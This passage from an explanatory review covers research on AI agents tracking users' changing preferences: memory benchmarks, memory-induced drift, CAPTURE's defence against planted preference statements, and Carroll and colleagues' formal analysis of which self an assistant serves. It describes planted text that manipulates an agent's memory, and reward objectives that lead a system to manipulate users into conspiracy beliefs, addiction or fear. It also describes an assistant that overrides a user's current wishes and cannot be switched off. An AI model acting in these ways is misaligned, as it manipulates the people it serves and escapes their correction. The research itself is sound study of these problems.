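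Participants in the study also played five economic games with real money, deciding, for example, how much of a sum to share with someone else. In the earlier version, the normalised score for these games was 0.66, well below the score for the social survey. In the newer version, twins with interviews and surveys missed people's choices by an average of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Twins with only demographic details missed by 0.27, and predicting the average choice for everyone would have missed by 0.28. The information that improved predictions of people's opinions did not improve predictions of their choices in the games.

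Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how they act on them when money or reputation is involved. The twins also tended to choose more like a purely self-interested player than the participants did.

Normalised accuracy doesn't measure whether people do what they say. The woman who told her agent to stop buying chocolate biscuits would probably have said the same in a survey both times she took it. A twin that predicted her answer would score 100 per cent, even though the woman kept buying the biscuits.

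The problem is worse for medical decisions, because researchers mostly have to rely on hypothetical questions. Critics argue that people often can't tell how they would decide until they are in the situation. If the critics are right, a model trained and tested on such answers could score well and still be wrong about real decisions. The same doubt applies to the accuracy of relatives, whose guesses researchers can check only against what patients say they would want.

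Records of behaviour avoid part of this problem, and personal agents have plenty of them. Park and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model used records of people's everyday computer use, collected with their consent, to predict their later behaviour accurately and estimate its uncertainty well. But such records mostly cover things people do often. Someone may buy milk fifty times a year and sell a house once in her life, so an agent will have the least evidence about the choices where a mistake would do the most harm.

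## Whether predictions keep up when preferences change

How often an agent should expect a stored preference to go stale depends on how much people's preferences move from month to month.

### How much people change in three months

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants filled in seven surveys, about two weeks apart. Each time, they used a seven-point scale to rate 52 everyday preferences, including how much they liked spicy food, crowded places and competition. They also described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks, named six preferences that the plan could change, and gave each a score. In the following survey, they said whether they had gone through with the plan and scored those six again.

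The researchers had complete ratings for 470 events that had happened or were under way. After 17.5 per cent of them, between two and five of the six preferences had moved by at least three points. A three-point move would take someone from neutral about crowds to strongly disliking them. The percentage depends heavily on the threshold, rising to 45.7 per cent for moves of at least two points and falling to 6.6 per cent for moves of at least four.

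These events didn't necessarily cause the changes. People often answer the same question differently two weeks later even if nothing much has happened, and Li and colleagues don't compare these events with the ones participants cancelled. Participants also picked preferences they expected the event to affect, so their other preferences may well have changed less. Nearly all the participants were under 40, and 139 of the 160 worked in data annotation or AI training.

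At every survey, participants also forecast their own later ratings. Such forecasts matter for standing instructions, because a woman who orders a weekly chicken until further notice is in effect predicting that she will keep wanting it. Economists have described a "projection bias", in which people expect their future tastes to resemble their present ones more than they actually will. The forecasts could show whether these participants had this bias, but Li and colleagues don't report how accurate the forecasts were. The study therefore doesn't yet show how well people predict their own preferences three months ahead, or whether an agent could do better.

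### Learning or noise

Someone's answers can change even when what she wants hasn't. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in things like years on the waiting list, how many children depended on them and how much they used to drink. The researchers analysed answers from 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 choices, and six of them came up twice in every session.

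On average, people changed their answers to the repeated choices 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. People who weighed many features of the patients were also less consistent, which suggests that inattention didn't cause all the changes.

Some participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. Suppose a participant starts by weighing all eight features, and by his fourth session looks almost entirely at which patient would gain the most years of life. He may have worked out what matters to him, or he may be tired of comparing kidney patients. A system that learns from him should follow the change in the first case and ignore it in the second, but his choices would look the same in both. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't distinguish the two cases from choices alone, and also need to learn people's reasons.

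Instability also made people harder to predict. Models trained on each person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and apparent way of deciding both shifted than for people who were stable in both. For the unstable group, errors also tended to increase with time since training. The study covered only days, though, and real changes of mind may be more common over months.

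A grocery agent faces the same problem when the woman who always drinks oat milk adds a carton of dairy milk to her basket. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that she has recently switched. If she hasn't, she still buys dairy in 10 per cent of weeks, perhaps for a guest. If she has, she buys it in 90 per cent of weeks. After one carton, the probability that she has switched is

(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.32

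An agent that rewrote her profile at this point would be wrong about two times in three. After two straight weeks of dairy purchases, the probability that her taste has changed is 81 per cent, and after three weeks it is 97 per cent, but by then the agent may have bought several cartons of oat milk that she doesn't want. The calculation also assumes that each week's reason for buying dairy is independent of the last, whereas a guest who stays for three weeks would leave the same receipts as a change of taste.

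### Separating forgetting from failing to update

When an assistant acts on a stale preference, it may have lost track of what the user said, or it may have remembered her old statement but missed the change. Li and colleagues built a test to distinguish these two failures. They used language models to write six months of conversations for each of 360 simulated users, about a 400-page book's worth of text per user. They used the human study to guide how often and how much the simulated users' preferences changed. Each change follows a life event, which the user mentions without stating the new preference.

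The test has 4,245 questions. Each offers five replies, and the model has to pick the one that best suits the user now. If her preference has changed, one of the four wrong replies fits her old preference. If the model uses neither the old preference nor the new one, its errors should be spread evenly, with about 25 per cent falling on that reply. The share should be higher if the model still relies on the old preference.

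In one item, the simulated user runs a restaurant in Philadelphia. In September, after a breakup, she tells the assistant that she likes its stories and imagery. Over the next two months, her restaurant has a fire, the community helps rebuild it, and it wins a heritage award. In December, the night before a radio debate about rezoning her block, she asks for a jolt of confidence. The possible replies are a story, a three-step plan, reflective questions, quick tips, and sympathy. The story fits her old preference, but the correct answer is the plan, because the software that generated her history changed her preference to step-by-step plans in November.

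It isn't obvious why a fire and an award would make someone prefer plans to stories. The researchers checked 60 items by showing three people the old preference, the user's messages about the event and the five possible preferences. At least two of the three chose the intended answer for 86.7 per cent of the items, but all three did for only 70 per cent. So people can guess most of the changes, though the test probably marks some reasonable answers as wrong.

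### How the models did

The main test covered 25 models from OpenAI (GPT-4o to GPT-5), Google (Gemini 2.0 to 3.1) and Anthropic (Claude 3.5 to Claude Opus 4.5). Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 52.8 per cent correct. Ten models scored below the 20 per cent that random guessing would get.

These scores are low partly by design. Li and colleagues kept only about one in eleven candidate questions, those that five models had all got wrong without the full history. When they relaxed this filter, average accuracy rose by 11.9 points. The scores therefore don't show how often an assistant would get an ordinary request wrong.

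All 25 models picked the outdated reply in more than 25 per cent of their errors, which is about the share that evenly spread errors would give. The average was 29.2 per cent. Most of the excess comes from one of the three sets of questions, each generated by a different model. The share was 38.2 per cent for the questions from OpenAI's o3, and 25.7 and 24.6 per cent for the other two sets.

The models were less accurate on changed preferences, averaging 25.1 per cent compared with 27.9 per cent on unchanged ones. This drop was small but more consistent, with a similar gap in all three sets. The models also got most of the questions about unchanged preferences wrong, so missing a change explains only a little of their difficulty.

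A separate test of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, gives better evidence about updating. Li and colleagues varied what the models received on 200 items about changed preferences.

| What the model received | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| The full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The relevant conversations and a sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |

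Removing more than 90 per cent of the text didn't help either model, so neither was just failing to find the right passage. Adding one sentence in which the user says what she now prefers raised accuracy by 22 points for Astra and 11 for Argon.

The researchers also tried an irrelevant sentence about clearing out an email inbox. It made no real difference to Astra's score but raised Argon's by 4.6 points, so part of Argon's gain may not have come from learning the new preference. Astra's gain is more convincing evidence that it had missed the change. But Astra still got about half the items wrong when the history stated the new preference outright, so it also had trouble using that information.

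People rarely say that their preferences have changed, but an agent could ask when a user mentions a new job or a diagnosis. In the human study, large shifts followed fewer than one event in five, so the agent would usually find no large change when it asked.

### What an agent keeps

An agent that has served someone for years can't easily reread all its records before each order, so it usually searches them for relevant passages or relies on notes it made earlier. Both methods can miss evidence that the person's preferences have changed.

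When Li and colleagues replaced the full history with the ten messages that best matched the question, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52.1 per cent to between 40 and 42 per cent, depending on the search method. Evidence of a change often looks unrelated to the preference it affects. If a user writes that her doctor is worried about her blood pressure, a search for her opinion of crisps may miss that message.

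Astra and Argon did worse when they answered from notes they had written on the relevant conversations than when they read the conversations directly. The researchers had told them to record in the notes any preference that had changed and why. Using the notes, Astra scored 21.5 per cent and Argon 42.0 per cent.

*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared memory designs on tasks closer to a personal agent's work, such as ordering deliveries and arranging travel. Its 56 simulated users have more than 2,000 preferences in total, some of which appear, disappear or change from one task to the next. The agent has to infer these preferences from conversations and records of searches, orders and reviews, many of which are irrelevant or misleading.

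The researchers tested three arrangements, in which the agent could read the user's whole history, keep and revise its own notes, or search stored records for those most similar to the task. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score with the whole history, 50.3 per cent. It scored 45.4 per cent with notes and 43.0 per cent with search.

Chen and colleagues write that most models got worse when they relied on memory, but notes lowered the score in only 13 of the 27 setups they tested, while search lowered it in 17. The strongest setups lost accuracy with both methods, but several weaker models did better with notes, perhaps because they struggled with a long history. The best way to store a profile may therefore depend on the model that reads it.

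Better memory would solve only part of the problem. Even when given the users' true preferences, Claude models averaged 51.2 per cent and DeepSeek models 52.7 per cent. When two DeepSeek models made errors, they had often picked popular or highly rated items instead of what suited the user. Agents also did badly on tasks where they first had to find out something they didn't know. Claude models averaged 27.4 per cent on these, compared with 46.0 per cent on tasks that only required them to use known preferences. An agent that rarely recognises what it doesn't know is unlikely to ask whether an old preference still holds.

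### The right preference in the wrong place

A preference can also be current but irrelevant to the task. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who skims novels. At work, he asks an agent to merge a large product catalogue into a live system. The agent should check the data thoroughly, but the memory of his reading habits can lead it to choose a quick check instead. The "drift" in the title is a change in the agent's settings, not in the user's preferences.

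The researchers' test, MEMDRIFT, has 105 such scenarios. Each pairs memories of a personal trait, such as impatience, thrift or comfort with risk, with a professional task where the trait shouldn't matter. For each task, the researchers recorded the important settings a model chose without memories, then measured what share of those settings got worse when they added memories. With memories of the trait, the share ranged from 0.38 to 0.83 across eight models, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 for neutral memories of similar length and detail.

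These figures come from deliberate worst cases, since the researchers used software to revise each scenario repeatedly so that it caused as much drift as possible. They warn that the results don't measure how often drift happens in ordinary use. Some memories also shared words with the settings they affected. When the researchers swapped memories between scenarios to remove this overlap, the excess over neutral memories fell from 0.43 to 0.18 for GPT-5.4, but only from 0.74 to 0.63 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

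Three common memory programs didn't prevent the problem. They often dropped the personal context when they stored a preference, so they could turn a remark about novels into a general instruction to be quick. The grocery agent's note saying "no peanuts" has the same fault if it doesn't mention that the nephew's visit is the reason.

Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories reduced the share of worsened settings from 0.50 to 0.33, still far above the neutral level of 0.07. A filter that screened memories before the model saw them removed every harmful one in MEMDRIFT, where the personal and professional material is easy to separate. In a harder set of cases, the filter kept only 61 per cent of the relevant memories and let through 10 per cent of the irrelevant ones. One memory relevant to meal planning was that a user follows the ethics of the philosopher Peter Singer, which suggests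 that the user is vegetarian.

This makes it hard to correct the failures in HorizonBench simply by having agents infer more. An agent that draws connections more readily would be better at linking a diagnosis with crisps, but it could also wrongly link a reading habit with a database more often.

### Telling a real change from a bad record

Agents also have to decide whether a new statement reflects a change in preferences. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) gives the example of an agent whose user likes detailed technical explanations. In the sixth week, the agent reads a sentence saying that the user now wants short summaries without code. The user may have become a manager, or may want brevity only in daily meetings. The sentence could also be sarcastic, or someone else could have planted it in a document to influence the agent.

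Their system can respond to a contradiction in six ways. If the woman writes that she can't face another chicken, it could keep her old preference, add a new one for fish, narrow the old one to Sundays, or replace it. It could also quarantine the remark (store it but not use it until other evidence supports it) or ask her what she meant. The researchers set it to ask at most about once in twelve interactions.

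The system stores stable, contextual and short-lived preferences separately and lowers its confidence in each at a different rate. Without new supporting evidence, confidence halves after about 69 days for a stable preference, about a week for a preference tied to one setting, and about a day and a half for a passing goal. These figures leave out an adjustment that the system learns. A single remark also can't overwrite a stable preference.

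Simpler systems often accept whatever is newest or trust only certain sources. Hossain and colleagues prove a limit on any rule that looks only at how long ago the agent last had support for the old preference and which channel the new statement came through. Let *A* be the share of planted statements that the rule accepts and *R* the share of genuine changes that it rejects. Against an adversary who imitates genuine changes as closely as possible,

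*A* + *R* ≥ 1 − δ

δ measures how different planted and genuine statements still look on those two features, from 0 if they look the same to 1 if they never overlap. If δ is 0.3, a rule that rejects only 20 per cent of genuine changes must accept at least half of the planted statements. Asking the user can avoid this limit because her answer is new information.

In a test with simulated conversations, the full system did better overall than the simpler rules.

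| Method | Genuine changes followed | Harmless remarks wrongly stored as changes | Planted claims that affected a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour the newest statement | 85.7% | 41.2% | 51.6% |
| Accept only what comes through the user's own channel | 74.1% | 19.6% | 20.0% |
| Simpler model with the same training labels | 82.1% | 12.4% | 15.9% |
| CAPTURE | 83.5% | 8.9% | 11.5% |

Most of the improvement seems to come from training on labelled examples of real and false changes, since the simpler model performed almost as well. The system is less secure than it appears from the table. In a test where an attacker tailored its statements to CAPTURE, 24.7 per cent of them worked, compared with 22.1 per cent for the rule based on channels, a difference that could be due to chance.

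Hossain and colleagues also tested the system, without further training, on HorizonBench, which has no planted false statements. It resolved contradictions better than the method that favours the newest statement (0.72 against 0.58), but was no better at revising beliefs (0.78 against 0.79). Catching false changes and recognising real ones are therefore partly separate skills.

The researchers consider a change genuine if it is the user's own. If the woman says she now prefers ready-made sauce, a system like this should update her profile, even if the agent's earlier purchases helped change her mind. Whether her new preference should count for more than her old one is a separate question.

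### What simulated users cannot show

Researchers simulate users largely because real conversations don't record when a preference changed or why. In *AlpsBench*, Xiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out that conversations written by language models tend to resemble one another, and that the users in them reveal their preferences more openly than real people do. Xiao and colleagues therefore built their test from 2,500 real conversations with chatbots, but they had a language model write the new conversations in which users' details change, and people then checked the model's work.

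Hossain and colleagues tested their system by replaying the histories of 40 people who had used an assistant for two or three weeks. But when the system asked a question, the researchers supplied the correct answer from labels the participants had given. Real users may ignore a question, misread it, or not know what they want yet.

The human data behind HorizonBench only helped set how often preferences change and how far they move. A language model determined which new preference should follow from each event. In one example, a user who becomes a chief executive stops wanting Socratic discussion and prefers direct advice. A real chief executive might want more discussion, because fewer people now argue with her. A model could therefore do well on the test by matching that language model's assumptions about how people like her change.

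The simulated changes in HorizonBench are also sudden, and each is explained by an event. The woman's taste for ready-made sauce grew over several months, with no particular event for her to mention. The test's histories are written before it begins, so a model's actions can't affect what the user comes to want. The test can therefore show whether a model notices a change that has already happened, but not whether an agent would notice a change its own orders were causing.

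## Which version of a changing person to serve

Because of health problems, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat better, and tells it to refuse if she ever asks for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order her fast food. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) use this example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* to ask which preferences an assistant should serve when a person wants different things at different times.

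Better prediction won't settle whether to serve the earlier or the later Alice, because the assistant could be right about what each wants. Authorisation won't settle it either, because she gave both instructions and meant the first to override the second. Asking how her new wish arose would help if the assistant had caused it, but the cause may just be hunger.

### Whether Alice can bind her later self

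Economists have long studied people who plan one thing and do another. As Carroll and colleagues recount, Robert Strotz asked in 1955 why people save too little for retirement and then regret it. He proposed that their tastes stay the same, but the way they discount the future makes them abandon their plans.

Suppose a burger on Friday is worth 6 points to Alice and causes her 10 points of regret on Saturday, and she divides the value of anything *d* days away by 1 + *d*. On Monday, the burger counts for 6 ÷ 5 = 1.2 and the regret for 10 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.7, so she tells the assistant to refuse her the burger. On Friday evening, the burger counts for 6 and the regret for 10 ÷ 2 = 5, so she wants it. Exponential discounting, which reduces a value by the same proportion for every day of delay, can't produce this reversal. For example, if each day's delay halved the value, she would want the burger on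 both days.

According to Strotz, people can cope either by committing themselves in advance or by making only plans they expect to carry out. Alice's first instruction is an advance commitment. People who can't keep their own rules often ask someone else to enforce them, and Carroll and colleagues point out that an AI assistant could do this reliably, provided the person can't switch it off.

The case for holding Alice to her rule is that she foresaw this request and said what to do about it. If her latest instruction always overrides her rule, she can't use the assistant for self-control, although she could ask a flatmate to hide the biscuits. Making a rule for herself and having it enforced is also a way of governing her own life.

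But the Alice who made the rule couldn't foresee everything. Her doctor may have told her on Wednesday that her blood tests were fine. An assistant that still refused would be overruling a competent adult about her own dinner on the basis of an old instruction, and if she couldn't switch it off, she couldn't correct it. Carroll and colleagues also note that economists mostly studied self-control in cases where the right course seemed clear, such as smoking. It is much less clear whether Alice should have the burger.

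A lot depends on how tightly the rule binds her. She can still phone the restaurant if the assistant only refuses to place the order, but not if it blocks her card. She could also decide in advance that cancelling the rule takes 24 hours. Most Friday-evening cravings would pass in that time, but she could still drop the rule if she wanted to on Saturday, and waiting a day for a burger does little harm.

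### Weighing one self against another

Even if Alice's change of mind lasts, her earlier wish might still matter, just as a dead friend's wishes seem to matter when people carry them out.

Carroll and colleagues trace much of the modern debate to the philosopher Derek Parfit. He considered whether people could judge their lives timelessly, without giving the present a special place, and concluded that they can't in practice because they always judge from a particular time. He also described a "present-aim" theory, on which it is rational to act on one's current aims. On this theory, Alice has no reason to obey a wish she has given up.

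Philosophers sometimes ask whether a desire was conditional on its own persistence. A boy who asks in June for a toy train at Christmas probably wants it only if he still likes trains in December. If he prefers football by then, buying him a ball instead does him no wrong. But Alice wanted the assistant to refuse precisely when she no longer wanted it to. Her instruction is therefore harder to dismiss as out of date, though this doesn't show that her earlier preference should override her later one.

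Richard Pettigrew proposes, as a compromise, deciding by a weighted average of what a person's past, present and future selves value. Suppose the Alice who made the rule scores a fast-food dinner at −8, the hungry Alice scores it at 6, and the Alice of next month will score it at −3. If all three count equally, the average is about −1.7 and the assistant should refuse. If the present Alice gets half the weight and the others a quarter each, the average is 0.25 and it should order the dinner.

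So the answer depends on the weights. Carroll and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose them for a series of decisions, and that reassessing them at each decision can produce inconsistent plans. Under the second rule, for example, Alice's present self on Monday scores the dinner at −8, so the result is −3.25 and the assistant should plan to refuse on Friday. On Friday, under the same rule, it should order. The scores may also count some selves twice, because Alice's present preferences may already include concern for the Alice of next month.

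The transformative experiences that L. A. Paul discusses, such as becoming a parent, raise a further problem for the average. Before having a child, a woman can't know how her future self would score being a parent, because she could learn that only from the experience. An agent with data on thousands of parents could estimate what most of them say, but she may not learn much about herself from that estimate.

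Paul and Cass Sunstein suggested a simpler test for nudges, which is whether the person thinks afterwards that she is better off. Pettigrew objected that a manipulated person may approve of the result, and proposed that she should agree both before and after the nudge. Carroll and colleagues include a version of this stricter test in one of their proposals.

### Putting a changing person into a formal model

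So far, the assistant has had to choose between versions of Alice who would have existed whatever it did. In a second version of the example, its designers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction. It learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more in the long run than urging her to eat well, so it supports her fast-food habit. She ends up genuinely content, but she might have been horrified by this outcome when she first asked for help.

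Designers often describe this sort of problem as a Markov decision process. At each step, the system sees the state of the world and takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and the system receives a reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward over some number of steps, called the horizon. A standard model has one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues instead define a dynamic reward Markov decision process, written ⟨*S*, Θ, *A*, *T*, *R*⟩:

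- *S* is the set of possible states of the world, such as what is in the fridge.
- Θ (theta) is the set of "cognitive states" the person could be in. Each one, θ, covers everything that affects how she judges an outcome, including her preferences, beliefs and mood. It is convenient to call these her possible selves.
- *A* is the set of actions the system can take.
- *T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*) is the probability that the world moves to state *s*′ and the person becomes θ′, if the world was in state *s*, the person was θ and the system took action *a*.
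- *R* contains one reward function for each self. *R*(θ; *s*, *a*, *s*′) is the score that self θ gives to the step from *s* to *s*′ through action *a*.

An action can change the person as well as the world, and the person's present and possible future selves can rate the same action differently. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous when no policy is best according to every self the person could become. Someone then has to decide which selves' ratings count.

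A designer still has to choose which version of a person to serve, even when writing a single reward function that treats the person's self as one more fact about the world, like the contents of the fridge. If a step turns the Alice who wants salad into the Alice who wants a burger, the designer has to decide whose opinion of that step the function uses.

### Why it pays to convert Bob

Bob doesn't believe in conspiracy theories. At each step, an AI system can show him some or do nothing. If it shows him some, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and if it does nothing, he goes back to his natural self. His two selves give these scores:

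| | Showing conspiracy theories | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he naturally is | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

Natural Bob would want the system to leave him alone even if he became a conspiracy theorist, but Bob as a conspiracy theorist would want to see more conspiracy content even if he later stopped being one.

One seemingly reasonable goal is to satisfy Bob at every moment, scoring each step by his preferences at that step. Showing him the first conspiracy theory then scores −100, because he is still natural Bob when he sees it. Each later one scores 100. Over *n* steps, always showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 + 100(*n* − 1), while always doing nothing scores 10*n*.

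| Horizon | Always show | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | −100 | 10 |
| 2 steps | 0 | 20 |
| 3 steps | 100 | 30 |
| 10 steps | 800 | 100 |

Once the horizon exceeds two steps, the best policy is to convert Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him one, because he is easier to please that way and the objective counts his initial dislike of the idea for only one step. Nobody has to program the system to spread conspiracy theories or to lie for this to happen.

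Always siding with a person's original self seems wrong in a second example from Carroll and colleagues, which has exactly the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She hates the nudge while tired, but once she is energised, she wants the trainer to nudge her whenever she is tired. Many people who think the system should leave Bob alone would also think the trainer should nudge Diana.

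If they are right about both cases, no rule that uses only the scores can get both right, because the scores are identical. The nudge may also be paternalistic, and Diana may have a good reason to stay on the couch. Either way, a designer needs information that isn't in the table, such as how conspiracy theories and exercise affect people.

### Planning further ahead

Bob's case is partly an instance of a more general result. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about a person with two possible selves in a finite, predictable world. The person changes only if the system takes a particular action, and the change is permanent. Suppose the best average score per step that the system can achieve is higher, by some fixed margin, after the change than without it. Then every best policy for maximising moment-by-moment satisfaction over a long enough horizon will change the person.

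This happens because the loss from the change is limited, while the gain builds up at every step. Suppose a man who likes cooking rates each week 6. If an agent pressed him to give it up, he would rate the first week −50 and every later week 7. Over *n* weeks, his ratings would total −50 + 7(*n* − 1) if the agent pressed him and 6*n* if it left him alone, so pressing him gives the higher total from the 58th week onwards. An agent that plans two months ahead would let him cook, but one that plans two years ahead would press him to stop.

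Bob doesn't quite fit the theorem, because he recovers as soon as the system leaves him alone. But the same arithmetic applies to him, with one bad step followed by many good ones.

A shorter horizon isn't a reliable fix, because a system that plans only one step ahead will choose clickbait, which pleases a user now but makes her distrust the recommendations later. A system that plans further ahead may learn to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues say this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. They also warn that a longer horizon could let a system learn to increase its reward by making people addicted.

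### The reluctant poet

Another apparent remedy is to count only the scores given by the person's initial self. This protects Bob if he starts as his natural self, which scores every step of inaction at 10 and every conspiracy theory at −100. But if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the best policy is to keep him one. If he then returned to his natural self by chance, the system would convert him again, even though he would then object. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

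In a stranger case adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though he knows it might not make him happy. He does nothing to pursue this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to start. If he becomes a poet, he will hate it.

An assistant that follows Derek's initial preferences should encourage him to become a poet and keep encouraging him for as long as it can. His initial self scores this highly, but the poet he becomes scores each step at −10. The assistant therefore makes Derek unhappy with his life, even though its objective was meant to remove any reason for changing him. Carroll and colleagues say it is easy to construct cases where the later self is arbitrarily unhappy.

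Using Derek's final preferences gives an even odder result. The best policy is to keep him writing poetry until the last step and then stop encouraging him, so that he becomes ambitious again in time to give those years a high score.

### Eight objectives compared

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives a designer might choose for a person who changes. In the table, *n* is the horizon, and θ₀, θₜ and θₙ are the person's selves at the start, at step *t* and at the end. *R*(θ, *t*) is the score self θ gives to step *t*, and Σ adds up the scores for all the steps. For all but the last objective, the system maximises the expected value of the formula.

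| Objective | Formula | Motivation | Flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ *R*(θₜ, *t*) | The self who lives through a moment should judge it | Converts Bob if the horizon exceeds two steps |
| Final reward | Σ *R*(θₙ, *t*) | People often judge better in hindsight | Converts Bob even with a horizon of one step |
| Initial reward | Σ *R*(θ₀, *t*) | Ignoring later changes should remove the reason to cause them | Can lock people in, and makes Derek a miserable poet |
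| Natural shifts reward | Σ *P*(θₜ = θ if the system does nothing) × *R*(θ, *t*), also summed over every θ | People change without AI, and the objective should allow for that | Gives up on helping people change for the better, and still makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ *R*(θₜ, *t*), using only policies under which the person changes just as she would if the system did nothing | It rules out influence directly | Rules out good influence too, and may allow little beyond doing nothing |
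| Myopic reward | *R*(θₜ, *t*) for the current step only | A system that ignores the future has no reason to shape it | Still chooses clickbait, and is less capable |
| Privileged reward | Σ *R*(θ′, *t*), where θ′ is the self the designer trusts | One self may be the best judge | Someone has to pick that self, and the system may still change the person into another |
| ParetoUD | No formula of this kind: every self must score the policy at least as high as doing nothing, and no other such policy may be better for one self without being worse for another | The system should leave no self worse off than if it didn't exist | Doing nothing may be the only policy that passes |

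The result for final reward follows from the same scores as before. If the system shows Bob one conspiracy theory, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and scores that step at 100. If it does nothing, he scores the step at 10. The system's action therefore determines which version of Bob scores it.

Natural shifts reward fails Derek because he would have kept wanting to be a poet if the assistant had left him alone. Judging by the preferences he would naturally have had is therefore the same as judging by his initial ones.

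The version of a person that a system serves doesn't have to be one that has ever existed. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", for example, is based on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. A designer can't ask these hypothetical people what they want, and so would have to guess.

Carroll and colleagues worked out the best policies under different objectives in five cases, including those of Bob, Derek and Diana and one about clickbait. Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD were the only objectives that never led to a policy the researchers judged clearly undesirable. Constrained real-time reward led to doing nothing in all five cases, and ParetoUD in four, counting ordinary news as doing nothing in the clickbait case.

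### When every self must agree

The "UD" in ParetoUD stands for unambiguous desirability. A policy has this property if, for every self θ the person could become,

expected total score from θ under the policy ≥ expected total score from θ if the system does nothing

This objective extends Pettigrew's test from a single nudge, judged by the person before and after it, to a series of actions judged by every possible self. It allows a system to change someone if every self is at least as happy with that as with the system doing nothing. The Pareto condition then rules out any policy if another acceptable policy is better for at least one self and worse for none.

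In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and all of Taylor's possible selves agree that remaining stuck is the worst outcome. Suppose they give these scores:

| | Stay stuck | Become a cook | Become a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided Taylor | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Taylor as a cook | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| Taylor as a teacher | 0 | 3 | 8 |

The assistant may encourage either career, although the cook and the teacher disagree about which is better. But if the cook scored teaching at −1, the assistant could no longer encourage Taylor to teach, even though the other two selves would be very happy with it. Every possible self has a veto, so the more selves a person could become, the more likely one of them is to object.

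The veto works only in favour of doing nothing. Natural Bob can block the conspiracy theories, but if Bob were a conspiracy theorist, he couldn't block inaction, even if he hated it, because every other action is judged against inaction. The same rule would stop the trainer from nudging Diana. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no action passes the test, designers should ask whether to build the system at all. That is reasonable for a feed that might convert Bob, but it would be an odd reason to deny someone a personal trainer they had signed up for.

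Passing the test doesn't guarantee that a policy is acceptable either. In the fifth example, Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one less than he aims for. If the system frightens him about dehydration until he aims for three, he drinks the two he originally wanted. Under ParetoUD, the system should frighten him. But Charlie's score for his situation then drops from −1 to −5, because he is anxious and still drinks less than he aims for. The test compares how each self scores the two courses of events, so it can miss the harm of turning one self into another. Carroll and colleagues leave open whether this result is acceptable, though anyone who cares how a preference arose would object to the use of fear.

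### What the comparison assumes

Several of these objectives depend on what would happen if the system did nothing, which is often unclear. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the default and say that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. If doing nothing means that Alice's assistant places no order, her earlier self can veto the burger. But if she has a standing order for pizza every Friday, the pizza arrives by default, and the Alice who wants it can veto cancelling it. Which Alice gets her way therefore depends on the default, although neither has given a better reason.

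The model also requires a known set of possible selves, so someone has to decide what counts as a different self. If hunger makes Alice a different self on Friday evening, that self gets her own veto. Otherwise she is the same person, only hungry, and her preferences may not have changed at all. Methods for learning people's reward functions don't separate these cases well, because they pick up moods, beliefs and biases along with preferences.

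The set includes only selves the person could become under some policy. It leaves out a wiser self whom she admires but will never be, and adding that self would create another veto under ParetoUD. To learn which selves are possible, researchers would probably have to study many people and assume those in the same cognitive state change in the same way. Carroll and colleagues argue that assuming all this is known strengthens their conclusion, because the problem of choosing between selves remains even with perfect information.

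An objective that adds up scores from different selves also makes sense only if the scores are comparable. Suppose a man scores an evening at 5 if his assistant leaves him alone and at 0 if it sends him jokes. Jokes one evening put him in a generous mood the next, when he scores a quiet evening at 25 and an evening of jokes at 20. He prefers to be left alone in either mood. Leaving him alone for ten evenings earns 50 points, but sending jokes on the first nine and none on the last earns 0 + (8 × 20) + 25 = 185. Carroll and colleagues use these scores to show that real-time reward, which scores each evening by his preferences at the time, can favour a policy that every self dislikes.

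A defender of real-time reward might reply that Bob's scores were wrong. If he minds spending the next ten years as a conspiracy theorist, his natural self should have scored it far below −100. But then the conspiracy theorist could raise his scores to offset this, and natural Bob would have to lower his again. Asking people for scores gives each self a reason to exaggerate, and nobody can check one self's scores against another's.

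ParetoUD avoids this problem because it never compares one self's points with another's. It checks only whether each self prefers the policy to nothing, so it also can't let a large gain for one self outweigh a small loss for another.

Carroll and colleagues doubt that there is a single correct objective for people who change, but they are cautiously optimistic that AI systems can still help them acceptably. Friends and teachers help changing people all the time without a theory of which self to serve. They also know a lot about the person that isn't in the scores.

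### Falling behind a changing society

An assistant that hesitates to change its user can hold her back if the world around her is changing. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue this in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, using a mathematical model and simulations of 1,000 people, each with a personal assistant.

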